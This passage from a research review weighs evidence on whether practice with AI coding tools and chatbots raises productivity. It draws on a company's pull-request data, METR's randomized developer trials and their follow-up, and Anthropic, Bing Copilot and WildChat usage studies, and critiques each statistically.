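The results by seniority again concern domain experience. Copilot had been on general sale for only about three months when Microsoft's experiment began, so few developers can have had much practice with it. Those who had joined the company more recently were more likely to adopt it by the end (82% against 72%), and being offered Copilot raised their output more. The same was true of developers in junior posts and of those who had been less productive beforehand. Cui and colleagues point out that output may have risen more in these groups partly because more of them used the tool, or because they used it more.

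### A company that set out to double its output

The rollout with the clearest rise over time is also the most recent. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. Developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and later mostly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had no say in the analysis.

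Active developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Changes in staff do not explain the increase, because the 246 developers who were there throughout increased their output by even more. But it includes everything else that changed at the company over that year, and the estimated effect of AI is smaller under every method that tries to remove those other changes:

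| Method | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Raw change from early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Model with accumulated AI use, at the April 2026 level | 1.72 |
| The same, adjusted for each calendar month | 1.46 |
| Average effect over all months of AI use | 1.42 |
| The same, adjusted for each calendar month | 1.22 |
| Comparison only with developers who had not yet adopted (two versions) | 1.14 and 1.18 |

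He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The two lowest estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard. They may be too low if the benefit grows with use, because the methods behind them treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a company-wide trend. The estimates vary so widely that the data are much stronger evidence of a gain from AI than of its size.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started to use AI and kept growing. The estimated multiple was 1.51 three months after adoption, 1.55 after six months and 1.99 after nine. This looks like the learning curve that some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected, although its shape is odd, with hardly any growth between the third and sixth months and then a jump.

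Timing may also explain that jump. The company's records of Claude Code start in July 2025, and a developer who began then reached the ninth month in April 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, which many people regarded as large advances in coding. The data ended before developers who started in the autumn of 2025 reached their ninth month, so the last estimate is based on relatively early adopters, who were already much more productive than their colleagues before they used any AI.

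He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models but could not. They added a term to their statistical model for each new release and, as a check, one for a made-up release in August 2025, when nothing had come out. The made-up release had as large an effect as the real ones. Tool use at the company was rising so steeply that any date would have appeared to mark an improvement.

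Adjusting for each calendar month removes only what affects all developers equally in that month, such as holidays or a push from management. A better model helps heavy users more than people who hardly use it, and heavy users also have the most accumulated use. Some of the benefit from new models can therefore still be mistaken for a benefit from experience.

The measure of experience itself was the number of lines of code that AI tools had written for a developer up to the previous month. With the monthly adjustment, the fitted multiple for a developer with L such lines is

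e^(0.11 + 0.025 × ln(1 + L)).

This gives 1.12 at the start, about 1.38 after 5,000 lines and 1.46 at the level of April 2026, which is roughly 60,000 lines based on the published coefficients. A coding agent can write 5,000 lines within days, so most of the gain that the model attributes to accumulated use would come in a developer's second month. The next 55,000 lines would add only about 6% to output. He and colleagues chose the logarithm, and another curve might fit the data just as well. But their main estimate fits a quick early rise that then slows at least as well as it fits steady improvement over most of a year.

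A line count also doesn't measure skill. Productive developers accumulate more AI-written code because they are productive, a problem that He and colleagues acknowledge and reduce by using the previous month's total. Developers also used the tools far more intensively over time. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and by the end the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Some of that shift was surely learning, since developers had to discover which jobs they could hand over, but some came from letting an agent do the work instead of asking a tool for help, which newer models made possible for beginners too.

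Pull requests are a doubtful measure of productivity when everyone knows that management is counting them. He and colleagues looked for signs of padding and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting up work to raise the count would have made pull requests smaller. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and longer working hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. However, some of the bug fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, and nobody measured what the extra code was worth to customers.

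Much of the burden fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review grew to cover 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure would miss faults that take longer to appear. Part of the doubling may therefore have come from dropping work or putting it off.

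This company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited budgets and many new projects. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound. They cite a study of GitHub Copilot in the public sector, in which Viktoria Stray and colleagues followed developers over time and found no significant change.

Among developers, unlike among the support agents, senior staff gained at least as much as junior staff. The estimated gains were 27% for the lowest grade of engineer and around 40% for the grades above, although chance could explain the difference. The gains differed more clearly with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was 12%, which was not distinguishable from zero, even though the developers had the same tools and months to get used to them. He and colleagues link this result to a 2025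 trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI on mature open-source projects.

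## The developer trials that measured hours of tool use

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI. It asked participants how many hours they had spent with the main AI tool before the trial and added the hours they spent with it during the trial, so the data can be used to examine the learning curve directly. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with some of the same participants.

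In the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source repositories, software projects whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The developers had worked on their repositories for an average of five years, and the repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip for each task to determine whether the developer could use AI. The developers worked on the tasks in any order, logged their own time, usually recorded their screens and earned $150 an hour. On tasks where AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor,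 a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models of early 2025.

Because chance assigned tasks and not people, each developer's work without AI served as a comparison for the same developer's work with it. That makes a trial with only 16 people far more precise than it would otherwise be. Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε,

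where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is whatever the forecast missed. The quantity e^β is then the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, for tasks that looked equally hard beforehand. It came to 1.19, so the 246 tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. A simple comparison of averages gives 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

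The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were even further off: economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Working with the tool barely changed the developers' opinion of it, probably because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. Unlike the people in the image-generator experiment, a developer who spends two hours on a bug with AI gets no quick sign of whether it helped, which is a reason to expect slow learning even from heavy use.

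The developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI than at judging how much time it would save. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. But they overestimated the saving on all the tasks, so they used AI where it slowed them down.

### Looking for improvement with practice

About 93% of the developers had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. Everyone got a half-hour introductory call, in which they had to show that they could ask Cursor's agent to change a file, accept the change and undo it. During the trial, the researchers sometimes watched the recordings and emailed tips, such as tagging the relevant files when giving the agent a task.

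The trial itself added little experience. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed, at about two hours each, or roughly 17 hours per person. One developer did only one such task, while another did 15. Some of those hours involved no AI use, since developers never prompted a model in 16% of the recordings that METR labelled for tasks with AI allowed. Someone new to Cursor would therefore have ended the trial with between two and 30 hours of practice, less than a normal working week.

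Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before and those who had not by similar amounts. They also found no difference by experience with GitHub Copilot or with chatbots, but the chatbot comparison means little because 93% of the 16 developers had used chatbots, leaving only one who had not.

The researchers also recalculated the slowdown after leaving out each developer's first AI-allowed task, then the first two, and so on up to eight. It stayed about the same, whereas it should have shrunk if the developers had been struggling with the tool at the start.

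The most direct analysis grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor up to that point, both before and during the trial. Over the first 50 hours, the slowdown did not visibly shrink with experience.

Becker and colleagues stress that these samples are small to divide into subgroups. The published interval implies that the actual time for a task typically differed from the time predicted from the forecast by a factor of nearly two. With that much noise, and with the tasks split evenly between prior Cursor users and newcomers, AI's effect on prior users' times could have been about a quarter better or a third worse than its effect on newcomers' times without the trial detecting it. Even that estimate is optimistic because it treats the tasks as independent, although tool experience belongs to the person and the comparison was between seven people and nine.

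The analysis that dropped early tasks is weaker still. Only nine developers did more than eight tasks with AI, so dropping the first eight leaves 29 of the 136 AI tasks. Even if every task without AI stayed in the comparison, the interval would stretch from about 22% below the estimate to 29% above it. The slowdown could have disappeared completely by the ninth task without the analysis detecting the change. However, better models came out during the trial, which should have improved results on later tasks regardless of practice, and no improvement appeared.

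The three analyses can't rule out a gentle learning curve, but they are decent evidence against a very steep one. If some tens of hours with Cursor had turned a 19% slowdown into the nearly 40% time savings that the experts predicted, the gap between prior users and newcomers would have been about twice the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and that the effect of ten others, including lack of skill with the tools, was unclear.

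### The developers with more than 50 hours

The only developer in the study with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, however, completed tasks about 25% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues wrote that Cursor might have a high skill ceiling, meaning that very experienced users would benefit even in this setting.

After the paper came out, a second developer told Becker and colleagues that he or she had misreported earlier use of Cursor, which was more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding his or her tasks to the group with over 50 hours moves the group's estimate from about 25% faster to about zero. Becker and colleagues described this in a footnote but left the graph unchanged, to treat all the developers' reports the same way. The main text still refers to one developer with more than 50 hours.

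Commentaries often repeat the original result without the correction. In *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, published in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely names the developer as Quentin Anthony and puts his gain at 38%. Gergely warns that a sample of one is not representative but does not mention the second developer. He also reverses the figures for Cursor experience, writing that 44% of the participants had never used it, when 44% had.

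Neither the original figure nor the corrected one is strong evidence. Even if AI made no difference, a developer who did ten tasks with it and ten without could easily appear anywhere from 42% faster to 72% slower, assuming their times varied as much as those in the whole trial. No developer did more than 15 tasks with AI, so a saving of 25% or even 38% for one person could well be chance. The corrected estimate of zero is the average of two developers, one faster with AI and one slower.

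The correction also shows a weakness in the data on hours. Developers reported their hours from memory, and the exit survey offered answers as broad as "10 - 100 hours". If other developers also misjudged their earlier use, some experienced users would have been counted as newcomers and some newcomers as experienced, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller. This kind of error may partly explain the flat trend over the first 50 hours.

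Anthony's explanation of his result still helps describe what skill with these tools might consist of. He thinks the gain has very little to do with programming ability. As Gergely quotes him, he knows from experience that models can write tests and explain unfamiliar code but are poor at low-level code for graphics processors, and he uses them only where he trusts them. He sets a time limit when trying a model on a new kind of task, because it is tempting to continue when the answer seems close. While the model is working, he does something useful instead of looking at social media. Most of this skill is knowing when not to use a model. The developers were always free to work without AI, so anyone who judged this perfectly would never have been slowed down by it. The other developer with over 100 hours of use evidently hadn't gained enough from such habits to avoid a slowdown, unless that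 result was also due to chance.

### Whether a steep learning curve explains the slowdown

The best-known argument for the importance of practice came soon after the paper appeared, in a post by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that takes its title from the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Willison (2025) argues that developers need far more practice than most people expect before they benefit from AI tools. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and one of those who gained most was also among the most experienced with it. He thinks the trial mainly measured developers during a dip in productivity, when fitting a new tool into their work takes more time than it saves.

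Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that developers in several earlier trials had saved a lot of time with similar or less experience of their tools, so inexperience can't easily explain why this trial came out differently. His argument is a good one, and it fits the 2022 web-server trial, where programmers saved a lot of time although most were new to Copilot. But it holds only if beginners need the same amount of skill for every task. A model could write a basic web server from a short description, while getting a useful change to a million lines of old code might take much better prompting. If so, equally inexperienced users would save time on the first task and lose it on the second, and practice would matter more on the second.

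Rush also pointed out that over 90% of the developers had reasonable experience of prompting language models. Before the results were known, most outside reviewers who worried about experience worried only about prompting, and the common view was that Cursor is easy to pick up for anyone used to VSCode, the popular editor it is based on. The forecasters knew how much experience the developers had and still predicted large time savings. They did not expect inexperience to wipe out the benefit, so critics who blamed it afterwards were explaining the result in hindsight. However, the forecasts are poor evidence about whether inexperience was the cause, because the same experts were badly wrong about the result.

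He conceded that there might be a long tail of skills that people acquire only after hundreds of hours, and that the trial provides little evidence about them. Willison's theory remains possible in that form. If he were right about an early dip, prior Cursor users should have done better than newcomers, or people should have improved during the trial, and neither happened to any visible extent. The data are consistent with a curve that stays flat for 50 hours and then rises, but after the correction nothing in the trial supports the rise.

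In labelled recordings of tasks with AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. Even if practice eliminated both, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 104 minutes with it instead of 119, which is only close to breaking even. To save substantial time, they would have to get the model to do more of the programming correctly, which depends on the model as well as on the user. They accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated, and some of the rejected attempts might have succeeded with better instructions.

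Willison agreed that blaming a single factor was too simple. On reflection, he said, the most important one seemed to be how well the developers already knew their code.

### When unaided skill declines

Rush also objects that developers who have relied on AI for years may have become worse at working without it, like the translator whose own skill declined. This objection applies to every study of long-term users, and the decline could be large enough to hide a slowdown. If unaided times rose by a quarter while times with AI stayed the same, a 19% slowdown would be measured as a 5% saving.

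Becker and colleagues mention the possibility that the developer with over 50 hours of experience had become worse at working without AI. They have no evidence that this happened, and 50 or 100 hours with an editor seems too little to wear down skills built up over a decade. Such a loss is more plausible in people who have handed most of their programming to agents for a year. A trial could separate this loss from improvement at using AI by giving practised and new users the same fixed tasks and comparing their times with and without AI. METR's developers chose their own tasks, so a change in their average times could equally reflect a change in the tasks they chose.

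### How well the developers knew the code

The developers rated about half of the tasks beforehand on how familiar they were with that type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on tasks they could do largely from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. This comparison is in one respect more informative than those by tool experience, because the same developer, with the same experience of Cursor, could have both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

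Comments from the participants suggest the same. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves a change) for the first time and thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. Another, who looked after a very specialized part of his repository, said an agent could not possibly do better than he could. Some of what the developers knew was also missing from the code. One explained that a particular line was necessary because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, that the model lacked this information, and that this sort of knowledge was hard to pass on to it.

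This is an effect of domain experience, and it follows the familiar pattern in which the people who know most gain least. It also limits what we can infer from the trial about misuse. The model had little to add to these developers' work, so they had less to gain from practice with it. A misuse trial participant who is new to biology has far more to gain from a model, and perhaps more to gain from learning to use it well. A flat learning curve among experts working in their own code is therefore only weak evidence that the curve would be flat for people who need the model for almost everything.

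One participant's account suggests that the two kinds of experience may also interact. Domenic Denicola has run jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript, since 2012. He had used chatbots and code completion at weekends but had hardly any experience with agents, because his employer, Google, did not allow outside AI tools at work. He still doubts that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown. He thinks agent mode isn't hard to learn, and that METR's short training plus some reading was enough.

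Much of what he describes supports his view. The agent repeatedly failed to follow the conventions of the existing code, and it got stuck on simple tasks such as sorting file names. When he asked Gemini, Google's model, to implement part of a web standard, it kept adding a constant that the standard does not contain. More skilful prompting might not have prevented any of these problems.

But he did improve within the trial. When he had to write many similar tests, he refined his prompt until the agent produced three or four in a row that needed no changes, although it would later go wrong again and he had to start a new session. He decided against writing permanent instructions about jsdom for Cursor, or building extra tools for it, because the effort would not be worthwhile for nine tasks on a few weekends. He thought it would be worthwhile if he could use agents in his daily job.

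A short trial may miss part of the learning curve, because long-term users build up instructions, scripts and habits for a particular project, and nobody would develop these for 17 hours of work. This would also explain how agent mode can be easy to learn and still become more useful over months. But no one in the trial built such a setup and measured the result, so we can only guess how much it would have saved.

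### The follow-up with returning developers

METR began the second trial in August 2025 to learn how the effect was changing as the tools improved. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 were new recruits from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. As before, the developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI.

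| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Some posts reported this as a new finding that AI makes developers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects that this misreports the article. The figure applies to ten people, its interval includes zero effect, and METR itself considers the data unreliable.

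Something does seem to have changed for the returning developers. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of about 31%. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for that drop would run from about 5% to 50%. They are not fully independent, because the same people took part in both. The earlier figure also covers all 16 developers, not only those who returned. Even so, chance alone seems unlikely to explain the drop.

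The same developers went from losing time to saving it after months more practice, but the change can't be credited to practice alone because their tools also changed. In the first trial, developers mostly used Cursor and worked on one task at a time. During 2025, many of them moved to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task while the developer does something else, and the models behind these tools improved too. A developer who first used AI in the summer of 2025 would have had all of these advantages without any earlier practice.

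The new recruits offer a partial check, since they worked in the same period with access to the same tools. If practice since METR's first trial had made the difference, the returning developers should have gained more than the recruits. They gained about 15% more in relative terms, but the interval runs from 37% better to 16% worse. The recruits also weren't beginners. Many open-source developers were using agents by then, and there is no evidence that the recruits had less practice than the returning developers. The recruits' projects were smaller and younger, which should have made AI more useful to them. The comparison therefore can't confirm an effect of practice or rule out a large one.

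METR also changed how it recruited developers and collected tasks. It cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have affected who came back. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while an agent ran. A few produced work of a different quality with AI, for example with more tests or documentation, so the times with and without AI were not always for equivalent work.

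METR believes that developers were benefiting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates are probably too low. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The data are even weaker evidence for the effect of practice, because an exact figure for the increase still wouldn't separate the effects of better tools, more skilful users and a possible decline in developers' unaided performance.

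### People who refuse to work without AI

The most serious problem for METR was that more and more developers did not want to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. One wrote that he was torn between helping with the research and using AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. After the first trial, one participant had already said he was unlikely to join another round for the same reason.

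Such refusals distort the learning curve more than the average effect. Suppose newcomers to AI save 10% of their time, while half of practised users save 20% and half save 60%, for an average of 40%. If those who save 60% refuse to work without AI, a trial will measure savings of 20% for practised users and 10% for newcomers. The measured difference will be 10 points instead of 30, and the trial would need about nine times as many participants to detect it.

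Survivorship has the opposite effect, making practised users look better because disappointed users drop out. Gergely reports that in a survey of about 200 software engineers, those who had used AI tools for less than six months were more likely to view them negatively, and many non-users had tried the tools, been disappointed and stopped. In METR's follow-up the enthusiasts left, so the practised users who remained probably looked worse than they should. Records of use and randomized trials can therefore give different estimates of the value of practice, even if both are accurate for the people they include.

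Whether people keep using a tool depends on what they believe about it, and the first trial gives reason to doubt those beliefs. AI slowed down three-quarters of the participants, yet 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. They may have found the work more pleasant, or the tool may have helped them with other tasks, so long-term use is not good evidence that a tool saves time.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the follow-up data to estimate how much the missing tasks and people might matter. TFD found that AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole follow-up. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that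 these resembled the most favourable ones in the data, the overall saving rose to about 20%.

TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large effects, and picked the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger contrast. But the exercise could also underestimate the savings, since its result can't exceed the savings of the people who stayed. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If he was right, AI would have cut the time for those tasks by 90%, far more than anything in the data. He may well have been wrong, given how far off the developers' estimates were in the first trial. The data can't show whether he was right, because he withheld the tasks needed to check.

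METR is considering several new designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept some work without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI best, and would let METR see whether their unaided work had slowed down. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, since some would have to give up AI completely.

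Randomizing practice instead of access would avoid these refusals, since nobody would have to give up AI for the final test. In 2026, it would be hard to find programmers who have not already had much practice. This would be less of a problem in other fields, and professional programmers are not the relevant people for a misuse trial.

METR has not yet published a trial with such a design. The newest productivity study on its *Featured Research* page in autumn 2026 was a survey of 349 technical workers, who estimated their own gains (METR, 2026). In November METR also reported on how Anthropic uses AI in its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude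 Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The doubling also can't be attributed to practice, since the staff had switched to a better model in between.

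## Usage records and surveys of longer-term users

AI companies' records of ordinary use include the enthusiasts who stayed away from METR's second trial, because people don't have to give up AI to be included. The records also cover hundreds of thousands of people, while the developer trials covered dozens. They contain no comparable work done without AI, though, so they can show how well people do with a model but not how much they gain from it.

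### Success by sign-up date

*Learning curves*, a March report by Anthropic (2026), compared newer and longer-term users of its Claude models. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, drawn from its chat product, Claude.ai, and the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. Longer-term users had signed up at least six months earlier, some as far back as Claude's first release in March 2023. Everyone else counted as a newer user, including people who had joined the day before.

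Claude read each conversation and judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic's economists then fitted versions of the equation

S = α + β × L + controls + ε,

where S is 1 if the conversation succeeded and 0 if not, and L is 1 for a longer-term user and 0 for a newer one. Without controls, β is simply the difference between the two groups' success rates, which was about 5 percentage points. The economists then gave each narrow type of task its own baseline success rate, so that β compared only people doing the same thing, such as valuing a particular company. The gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also allowed for the Claude model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or private life, it came to about 4.

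The report's summary gives a success rate 10% higher for longer-term users, which sounds larger because it is a relative difference. It matches the 5-percentage-point gap if newer users' conversations succeed about half the time, since a rise from 50% to 55% is a relative increase of 10%. From the same starting point, the 4-point gap with full controls would be a relative increase of 8%.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with learning by doing, but notes that early adopters may be more technical and that people who got little from Claude may have stopped using it. The Decoder, a technology news site, omitted these caveats and wrote that getting good results from AI "is a skill that improves with practice".

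Better models can't have produced the gap, since everyone was using Claude in the same week and the last regression compares people using the same model. The controls may also remove some of the benefit of practice, because comparing only similar tasks and the same model leaves out gains from learning which tasks Claude does well or when to switch to its most capable model.

Differences between the users themselves are harder to control for. Sign-ups rose around the time of the sample and brought in more casual users, and personal conversations grew from 35% of Claude.ai use in November to 42% in February. Longer-term users typically asked for help with AI research, revising manuscripts or start-up fundraising, while the newest asked for haikus, sports scores and help with party food. The regression can control for the difference between writing haikus and revising manuscripts, but if two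 people are both revising manuscripts, it can't control for the domain experience of the one who has already published ten papers.

Claude's judgement of success can't account for an error that someone noticed in the valuation a week later. Success is also easier to recognize when a practised user states a clear goal, even if the answer is no better. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, checked a similar classifier by hand and found that in most of the conversations it had labelled incomplete, the user had no concrete task and had, for example, typed only "Hi". If new users have more of these aimless conversations, they will look less skilled than they are.

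The sign-up date is a crude measure of tool experience. Someone who opened an account a year ago and used it twice counts as a longer-term user, while someone who came to Claude last month after two years of daily ChatGPT use counts as a newer one. Misclassifying users this way makes a real effect look smaller. If 80% of the longer-term users and 40% of the newer ones were well practised, and practice raised success by 10 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only 4. The true effect of practice could therefore be larger than the published gap. It could also be zero, if the gap comes from differences in who joined and who stayed.

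Even if practice fully explained why longer-term users succeed more often with Claude, that would not show that they get more uplift from it. Suppose newer users succeed at 50% of their tasks with Claude and would succeed at 30% without it, while longer-term users succeed at 54% with it and would succeed at 40% without it. The longer-term users have a higher success rate with Claude, but their uplift is 14 points, compared with 20 for newer users.

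### Following the same people

Anthropic could test the learning explanation by following the same accounts from their first week, including those of people who later quit. This would remove the fixed differences between early and late joiners, though the effects of new model releases could still be mistaken for learning. Measuring experience by hours of use instead of account age would help, because people using the same models accumulate hours at different rates.

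Hicke, of Cornell University, and Tomlinson, of Microsoft Research, followed 11,905 individual users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Each user first appeared in the records between April and September 2024, after at least three months without any use. The researchers deliberately included many heavy users. They split each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last.

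Heavy Copilot users, active on 26 days or more, completed more of their tasks than people active on ten days or fewer. The difference was about 4 percentage points for simple factual questions, 8 for analysis and 19 for summarizing. These differences are weak evidence that practice helps, because the heavy users had behaved differently from their earliest conversations and individuals barely changed over time. Between the first and last quarter of their active days, individuals' completion rates rose by 0% to 2% and the complexity of their messages by 6% to 10%. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much over the same months, because people who joined later had different habits.

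This is the best available reason to doubt that Anthropic's 4-point difference reflects learning. Hicke and Tomlinson cite the Anthropic study as an analysis of differences between cohorts, which can arise without any change in individuals.

Their measure of success was unreliable, though. Two people who checked a sample of conversations agreed on whether the task had been completed only 62% of the time, and the classifier agreed with either of them no more often. Errors like these can hide a real improvement, but they would also tend to hide the differences between light and heavy users, which showed up clearly. A more serious limit is that about half or more of the conversations were simple look-ups, which leave users little to learn. People new to Copilot were also not necessarily new to chatbots, since ChatGPT had been public for 16 months by April 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that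 the differences between users are more inherent than learned, but some of the heavy users may have learned elsewhere.

Habits also settle early in another set of records. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. They separated what people asked for from the wording they wrapped around it, such as "can you" or "I want", and counted how many distinct kinds of each a person had tried by their i-th session. For the 2,032 most committed users, the averages followed

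kinds of request ≈ 0.65 × i + 0.90,

kinds of wording ≈ 1.00 × ln(i + 0.77) + 0.45.

After 20 sessions, a typical user had tried about 14 kinds of request but only three or four ways of phrasing them. Most of those phrasings dated from the first five sessions. People who wrote "please" in those sessions were 11.5 times as likely to use it later as people who did not. Users also did not converge on a shared style, though they might have if practice had led everyone to the same best way of asking.

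Zhu and colleagues had no measure of answer quality. They analysed only the wording of the first message in each session, and the later messages and background material they left out may matter more. In the trial of medical advice, for example, people went wrong by leaving out background such as their symptoms. Someone could keep the same three opening phrases for a year and still get much better at giving the model the information it needs, or at questioning its first answer. Habits were not completely fixed, since users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started experimenting again.

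Instruction can apparently change such habits. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), learners each had three sessions with a chatbot before training in how to prompt it and three afterwards. Their prompts and the overall quality of their conversations improved, with no detectable difference between the three groups, which were each taught a different set of guidelines. Because all three groups were trained, the study can't separate the effect of training from that of the earlier practice sessions. Still, the same people improved within a handful of sessions, few enough for many misuse trials to include.

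Records of programmers' work over time give mixed evidence on whether gains from AI grow with practice. According to *Evolving with AI* (2026), the number of characters that developers typed in their code editors rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The widening gap looks like a learning curve, but the tools were also improving, and typing is an odd measure of productivity for people whose tools write code for them. In its survey of earlier work, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that other researchers found large initial gains that faded after a few months. Those researchers inferred AI use from indirect traces, such as configuration files in public projects, so they will have misclassified some people.

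### Command of the task in coding sessions

Anthropic's second study of experience, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), is about domain experience rather than practice with the tool. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's apparent command of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner, while an accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

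The measure of success was stricter than in the March study. A session counted as a *verified success* if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. This happened in 15% of novice sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. On a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 77% for novice sessions and 91% to 92% for the others. These figures compare sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work and had similar estimated value. Most of the benefit came from a working grasp of the subject, and deep expertise added only a little.

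Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated failed attempts, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. These sessions are not directly comparable, because experts tended to get stuck on harder problems, and the estimated value of the work roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top.

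Someone could use Claude Code every day for a year and still get a novice rating on a first attempt at tax software. But the rating probably mixes experience with the task and experience with AI. Claude based it on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. Someone skilled at using AI would also be likely to give precise directions and choose good checks. The rating and the outcome also came from the same transcript, so if a session went badly for some other reason and Claude repeatedly corrected the user, a competent person could have looked like a novice.

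If the rating does mostly capture domain experience, we can use it to estimate roughly how much of the March gap such experience could explain. The smallest difference in verified success between novice and intermediate-or-higher sessions was 13 points. If the same difference applied on Claude.ai, novices' share of conversations would have to be about 30 points lower among longer-term users than among newer ones to explain the full 4-point advantage without any greater skill at prompting. A difference that large seems unlikely between people doing the same narrow task, but one half as large would explain half of the gap. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two studies covered different products and defined success differently.

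The seven months of data provide little evidence about the effect of practice. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, which is too few to follow individuals. Success rates rose over the period both for people in software jobs and for everyone else, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. But Anthropic released two major models in those months, and new users kept arriving.

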